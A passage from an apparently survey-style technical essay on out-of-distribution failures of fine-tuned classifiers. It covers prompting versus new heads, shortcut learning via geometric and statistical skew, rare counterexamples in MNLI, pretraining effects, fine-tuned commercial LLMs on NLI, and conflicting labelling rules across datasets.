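The prompted models beat those with a new head in all twenty combinations and beat LP-FT in eighteen. They were no better in-distribution, but they lost about half as much performance when moved to another dataset. LP-FT gained 0.8 points over a new head, close to the 0.7 points in Tomihari and Sato's experiment. In these two studies of RoBERTa, preparing the head helped text classifiers far less than it helped Kumar and colleagues' image classifiers.

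The domain shifts here are mild. Four of the five datasets are film reviews, and models trained on the short excerpts in one of these, Rotten Tomatoes, scored higher on SST-2 than models trained on SST-2 itself. But prompting also raised the scores of models trained on film reviews and tested on Amazon product reviews, by about three points in every case.

Raman and colleagues offer two reasons for the improvement: prompting adds no random weights, and it keeps the task close to what the model did in pretraining. They tested these explanations on news articles and yes-or-no questions by measuring robustness to deliberate word substitutions, so the results are only indirect evidence about new domains.

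RoBERTa's standard head has an extra layer of 768 × 768 random weights between the encoder and the class scores. Removing this layer made the classifier more robust, even though the small linear head that remained also started with random weights. Putting the layer back in front of a probed head undid some of the probe's benefit. These results suggest that the number of random weights matters, but a plain random linear head, the kind most of the theory is about, did about as well as a probed one.

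In another test, they used unrelated names such as "jack" and "john" to stand for the classes, and robustness barely changed. There is no reason to expect the output layer's rows for these names to point towards the correct boundary. In Kumar and colleagues' theory, damage depends on how well the starting head aligns with the correct one, so these names should have been nearly as harmful as a random head. At least for altered inputs, the benefit of prompting must come from something else.

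Prompting's advantage depends partly on pretraining. When Raman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a RoBERTa that had not been pretrained, prompting had no advantage. Pretraining provides an output layer of a suitable size, a representation of the blank that the encoder learned to make informative, and a familiar task, but the result does not show which of these matter. Fine-tuning with a new head normally uses the summary vector, which in BERT's case means little before fine-tuning, so prompting may succeed partly because it gives the classifier a better representation to start from.

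Averaging may also explain part of the prompted models' advantage. With a single phrase, these models were about as robust to altered inputs as models with a plain linear head or models trained with LP-FT. Most of their advantage in robustness appeared when Raman and colleagues averaged the scores over four phrases. They did not report a similar breakdown for accuracy on other datasets, so it is unclear how much of the 2.5-point gain on those datasets comes from not adding a new head.

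Developers still often add new heads to much larger models. A reward model, which is trained to score another model's answers, is often a pretrained language model with a new head that outputs one number. This head may therefore affect its encoder in the same way, but the text experiments described here don't establish that it does, because they used far smaller encoders. Raman and colleagues studied models with fewer than a billion parameters, and Brown and colleagues warn that larger models have qualitatively different features.

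## Failures that a different head would not cure

Raman and colleagues' prompted RoBERTa models had no new head, yet they lost 2.4 points of accuracy when tested on another review dataset, so something other than a badly prepared head must have caused the loss. Several causes can produce the same drop, but they lead to different predictions.

| Cause of the errors | Observation that would point to it |
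|---|---|
| Training left the boundary free | The errors change from run to run and fall where the training set has no examples |
| The training data favour a shortcut | The same errors return in every run, and adding or removing a few counterexamples changes how many there are |
| Pretraining gave the encoder unsuitable features | The same fine-tuning works better on a differently pretrained encoder, and a refitted head does not close the gap |
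| The two datasets label by different rules | Annotators who followed the training dataset's rule would agree with the classifier |

### Two ways a shortcut wins

*Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examines why classifiers rely on shortcuts they do not need. In the tasks it studies, one feature, such as an animal's shape, predicts the label perfectly in every domain, and a linear head that used only this feature would never be wrong. A second feature, such as the background, matches the label in most but not all training examples, yet gradient descent often finds a head that uses it. The paper attributes this to two properties of the training set, which it calls geometric skew and statistical skew.

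Geometric skew arises because a large group of examples usually contains harder cases than a small one. Suppose camels have label $y = 1$ and cows $y = -1$, and the representation has one coordinate for shape and one for background. In the many typical examples, the background equals $y$ and the least clear shape has the value $0.2y$. In the few atypical ones, the background is $-y$ and every shape has the value $y$. The max-margin head has the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 in favour of the correct class:

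$$0.2\,w_{\text{shape}} + w_{\text{back}} \ge 1, \qquad w_{\text{shape}} - w_{\text{back}} \ge 1.$$

Using shape alone requires a weight of 5. Using both features requires only $w_{\text{shape}} = 1.67$ and $w_{\text{back}} = 0.67$, so the max-margin head relies partly on the background. If a camel with a shape value of 0.2 appears in front of a cow's usual background, its score is $0.33 - 0.67 = -0.33$, and the head classifies it as a cow.

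Nagarajan and colleagues prove bounds on this effect. Let $r$ be the length of the shape weights needed for the atypical examples alone, divided by the length needed for all examples. With backgrounds of 1 and −1,

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{back}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

In the example, $r$ is 0.2 and the bounds are 0.11 and 4, which is a wide range. As the atypical group shrinks, $r$ approaches 0 and the lower bound approaches 1. At that limit, reversing the background is enough to cancel a margin of 1. Longer training does not remove the problem, because gradient descent moves towards the max-margin head.

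Statistical skew can cause trouble even when the max-margin head is correct. Let every shape equal $y$ exactly, and let a share $p$ of the examples have the usual background. The max-margin head now ignores the background, but gradient descent takes a very long time to reach it. With exponential loss, which behaves much like cross-entropy here, and weights that start at zero, the solution after training time $t$ is

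$$w_{\text{shape}} = \tfrac12 \ln\big[(1+2pt)(1+2(1-p)t)\big], \qquad w_{\text{back}} = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+2pt}{1+2(1-p)t}.$$

| Training time $t$, with $p = 0.9$ | $w_{\text{shape}}$ | $w_{\text{back}}$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The common examples push the background weight up early in training, and it never falls. Its influence fades only because the shape weight keeps growing. At $t = 10$, a camel with a shape value of 0.4 on the wrong background scores −0.11 and is misclassified. Further training corrects the error, and the score reaches 1.46 at $t = 1{,}000$.

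To isolate statistical skew in real networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with a spurious feature that agreed with the label and one with a spurious feature that disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the same boundaries fit the data before and after duplication. Networks trained on the unbalanced data still relied more on the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced data, both for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10 photographs with a coloured line added.

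These cases have features of both the free-head and shortcut accounts. A better boundary fits the training data perfectly, as the free-head account requires, but the frequency and difficulty of the examples push training in the same direction each time. A new head fitted to the same data would therefore tend to repeat the errors.

A shortcut does not have to be visible either. In another experiment, most training photographs of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a minority had a green one, with no correlation between tint and animal. When all the test photographs were green, accuracy fell by roughly 20 percent or more. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the drop to a hidden correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels.

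### Rare counterexamples in MNLI

BERT's accuracy on HANS also depends on how long it is fine-tuned. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI for 20 epochs instead of the usual three or four. Accuracy on held-out MNLI data levelled off around the third epoch, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Averaged over five seeds, BERT reached 62.5 percent on HANS, compared with the 53.8 percent that McCoy and colleagues had reported. MNLI accuracy was almost the same in the two studies, at 84.5 and 84.0 percent.

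Tu and colleagues attribute the late improvement to rare training examples that contradict the word-overlap rule. They found 727 MNLI pairs whose premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it. (McCoy and colleagues counted 261, presumably because they matched words differently.) The model learned such pairs slowly, and its training loss on non-entailment pairs with at least 80 percent overlap took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Accuracy on held-out pairs of this kind levelled off around epoch ten, compared with about epoch five for MNLI as a whole.

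They then removed non-entailment pairs from the training set, starting with those that had the most overlap. After they had removed 6.4 percent of the data, or about 25,000 pairs, most of the pretrained models did no better than chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect. Since 25,000 is far more than 727, the models must also have been learning from pairs with only partial overlap.

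This fits an explanation based on data coverage better than one based on a free head. If MNLI had left the boundary free around HANS's sentences, removing similar MNLI pairs would hardly have mattered, and further training would have had no errors there to correct. MNLI evidently does constrain the boundary there, but with so few examples that they have little effect in a short training run. Statistical skew would produce the same pattern, although Tu and colleagues did not test for it. The extra epochs also changed the encoder as well as the head. Because the constraints are weak, chance can still affect where the boundary falls. Across seeds, the standard deviation was 3.4 points on HANS and only 0.1 on MNLI.

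A few hundred counterexamples are not always enough. Tu and colleagues also trained models to recognise paraphrases among Quora questions, using a dataset with 247 counterexamples, pairs that use the same words but differ in meaning. On PAWS, a test set built from such pairs, BERT got only 36.1 percent right and the larger RoBERTa models did little better. When the researchers trained models directly on the two challenge sets, every model quickly reached 100 percent on HANS, but 11,990 PAWS examples raised accuracy only to about 90 percent. PAWS sentences are longer and more complex than those in HANS, and they do not come from a few templates.

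### What better pretraining can mend

BERT trained on MNLI from random weights scored 49.9 percent on HANS, so pretraining had helped BERT learn from the counterexamples. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, argue that pretraining helps with poor extrapolation but not with bias in the training data.

A shift is in-support if the new inputs could plausibly have come from the training source. For example, a classifier trained mostly on indoor cats and outdoor dogs might later be given many outdoor cats. A shift from daytime to night-time photographs is out-of-support if the training source contained no night-time photographs.

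They start by applying the frozen-weights result to logistic regression. If the loss has a minimum, the training data alone determine the part of the final weights that lies in the span of the training inputs. Pretraining supplies the starting weights, so in this model it can change predictions only for inputs that lie partly outside that span.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured how much more accurate pretrained image classifiers were on shifted data than would be expected of models trained from scratch with the same accuracy on unshifted data. Pretrained vision transformers had almost no advantage when a tint that had predicted the class in training no longer did, or when the class frequencies changed. They had a large advantage when the images had an unfamiliar tint or were upside down. The pattern was the same when fine-tuning started from a head already trained on the frozen encoder.

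Natural shifts gave similar results. Among 55 pretrained models, the largest advantage on ImageNetV2, a near replica of ImageNet, was 1.80 points. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the advantage was larger for images that looked unlike ImageNet than for those that could have belonged to it.

A new head and better pretraining can correct different errors. On FMoW's satellite images, pretraining and refitting the head on data balanced by region corrected errors on mostly different images, and combining the two corrected most of both sets. Changing the training data can also make a model more robust. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took photographs of women from CelebA, paired each with a copy edited to change the hair colour, and fine-tuned a CLIP model on 64 of these images. This model was more robust than the same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA. The small dataset contained no men, but its two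 classes differed in almost nothing except hair colour.

The in-support category is harder to apply to HANS because its sentences are artificial, yet MNLI contains some pairs of the same kind. Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider the benefit of pretraining on HANS compatible with their rule, because a pretrained model may extrapolate better from the few counterexamples. This is plausible, but it means a gain on HANS cannot be evidence against the rule. Their experiments also compared whole models, so errors on out-of-support inputs may come from the encoder, the head or a poor match between them.

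### Encoders with the same pretraining loss

Pretraining on the same data can also produce very different starting points for fine-tuning. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, varying only the random initial weights and data order. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines, each connecting two cities. In every fine-tuning example, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere, while the new-domain test mixed the two groups.

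The models' pretraining losses all lay within a 5 percent band, but their accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 7 to 50 percent. The median model got 89 percent right on new examples of the kind it had trained on. For most of the seven models fine-tuned repeatedly, the fine-tuning seed mattered far less than the pretraining seed.

Yang and Park next altered the representations directly. They trained two weak models to imitate the internal vectors of a strong one, both before and during fine-tuning, which raised their accuracy to 28 and 27 percent. When the weak models were trained to imitate the strong model's outputs instead, accuracy stayed at about 7 percent. In a separate version of the experiment, supplying each city's true coordinates raised accuracy from 17 to 90 percent, while shuffled coordinates had no effect.

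One variant resembles the inconsistent-encoder account. When no pretraining statement connected the Americas with the rest of the world, the models formed a separate map of each. Later fine-tuning on the missing connections did not join the maps, and none of 25 runs did well on the mixed examples.

These models write out a number, so they have no new classification head, and cities with known coordinates are much simpler than language. Still, the experiments show that training can fit one domain almost perfectly from a representation that works badly for another. Yang and Park repeated the imitation experiment with Pythia-160M, a small language model, on questions that require combining two facts. Accuracy rose from 22.2 to 40.3 percent, but only when the model imitated a late layer.

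*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) reports differences between image encoders that remained after a new head was fitted. One version of a network scored 80.9 percent on ImageNet and another scored 78.0 percent, but new linear heads for recognising flowers reached only 79.5 percent on the first version's representations, compared with 87.5 percent on the second's. The second version spread each class over more directions, and this measure predicted transfer to new classes better than ImageNet accuracy did. On corrupted images of the original classes, however, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, so the measure has not yet proved useful for the kind of shift at issue here.

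### Language models that write their answers

If random head weights were the main cause of OOD errors, fine-tuning a model without a new head should do little damage. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned commercial language models that write the label as text instead of using a new head. They trained the models on 10,000 inference pairs from SNLI and tested them on eleven other inference datasets.

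| Model | SNLI | Six harder sets | Five other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini before fine-tuning | 85.0 | 64.8 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini after fine-tuning | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash before fine-tuning | 82.4 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash after fine-tuning | 92.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| DeBERTa-large, trained on all of SNLI | 93.1 | 48.4 | 79.5 |

Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash improved their accuracy on SNLI but reduced it on the harder sets. Stacey and colleagues defined a set as harder if GPT-4o-mini scored below 70 percent on it, which may exaggerate that model's decline. But Gemini-2.0-Flash was not used to select the sets, and its accuracy fell even further. Fine-tuning can evidently reduce out-of-distribution accuracy without a new classification head.

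The language models still did much better on the harder sets than DeBERTa-large, a BERT-style encoder with about the same SNLI accuracy. But they are also larger, had far more pretraining, and may have seen some of the test data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the head. Nobody outside the companies that built these models can freeze them and refit their output layers to test that effect directly.

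Stacey and colleagues replaced up to 500 training examples per label. Choosing pairs about which GPT-4o-mini was uncertain raised its accuracy on the harder sets by 1.5 points, less than a third of what it had lost through fine-tuning. Short examples written by the model raised accuracy on the other five sets by 3.7 points, slightly more than the loss from fine-tuning, but did not help on the harder sets. Longer and more complex examples helped on both groups of sets, with gains of 1.3 and 2.6 points for GPT-4o-mini and 2.8 and 2.2 for Gemini-2.0-Flash.

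The subject matter of the added examples made little difference. Adding examples written for the genres in MNLI's training portion gave 87.8 percent accuracy on MNLI pairs from those genres, while adding short examples about other subjects gave 87.9 percent. If the main problem were that the training data did not constrain the boundary in each new domain, examples from that domain should have helped more than others.

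Choosing pairs that GPT-4o-mini got wrong did not help on the harder sets. Stacey and colleagues inspected 50 of these pairs and disagreed with the given label for 54 percent of them. They note that labelling inference pairs can be highly subjective.

### When two datasets define a class differently

A classifier can follow its own dataset's labelling rule perfectly and still lose accuracy on another dataset. Suppose two datasets contain the same mix of texts, but their labelling rules give opposite labels to 10 percent of them. Any two-class classifier is wrong under exactly one of the rules on each disputed text, so its error rates on the two datasets add up to at least 10 percent. A head fitted to the new dataset would restore accuracy there, but no single head could follow both rules. The inconsistent-encoder account predicts the same result, even though the encoder may be faultless.

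Hate-speech datasets define hate speech differently. According to the review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), one well-known collection counts only racism and sexism, another counts only hatred of women and immigrants, and two others count hatred of any group. A homophobic post therefore counts as hate speech in only two of the four. Two users wrote 65 percent of the hate speech in the racism and sexism collection, so a classifier could do well there partly through the shortcut of recognising their style.

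*Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) describes an encoder with a separate head for each of three emotion datasets, and compares the heads on the same texts for anger, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Their disagreements can change a study's conclusions. For example, the training dataset determines which of two collections of tweets appears to express more surprise.

All the heads receive the same representation of a text, so their disagreement cannot come from differences in how the encoder represents it. The disagreement does not prove that the definitions differ, though, since a text may resemble one head's training examples and not another's. Asking annotators to label the same texts under both definitions would separate the two causes. *Towards Weakly-Supervised Hate Speech Classification Across Datasets* (2023) notes that few studies have done so, because annotating hate speech is slow and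 difficult.

*Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much mismatched labels can matter in object detection, where a model locates and names objects in an image. The study accepted a predicted name if its meaning was close enough to the correct one. This raised the score of a detector trained on the COCO dataset from 0.286 to 0.322 on Objects365, another general dataset. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the same detector scored only 0.030 even with the looser matching. Different names for the same object therefore explained part of the loss on Objects365 but very little on Cityscapes. Looser matching cannot correct for two datasets that use the same name for different things.
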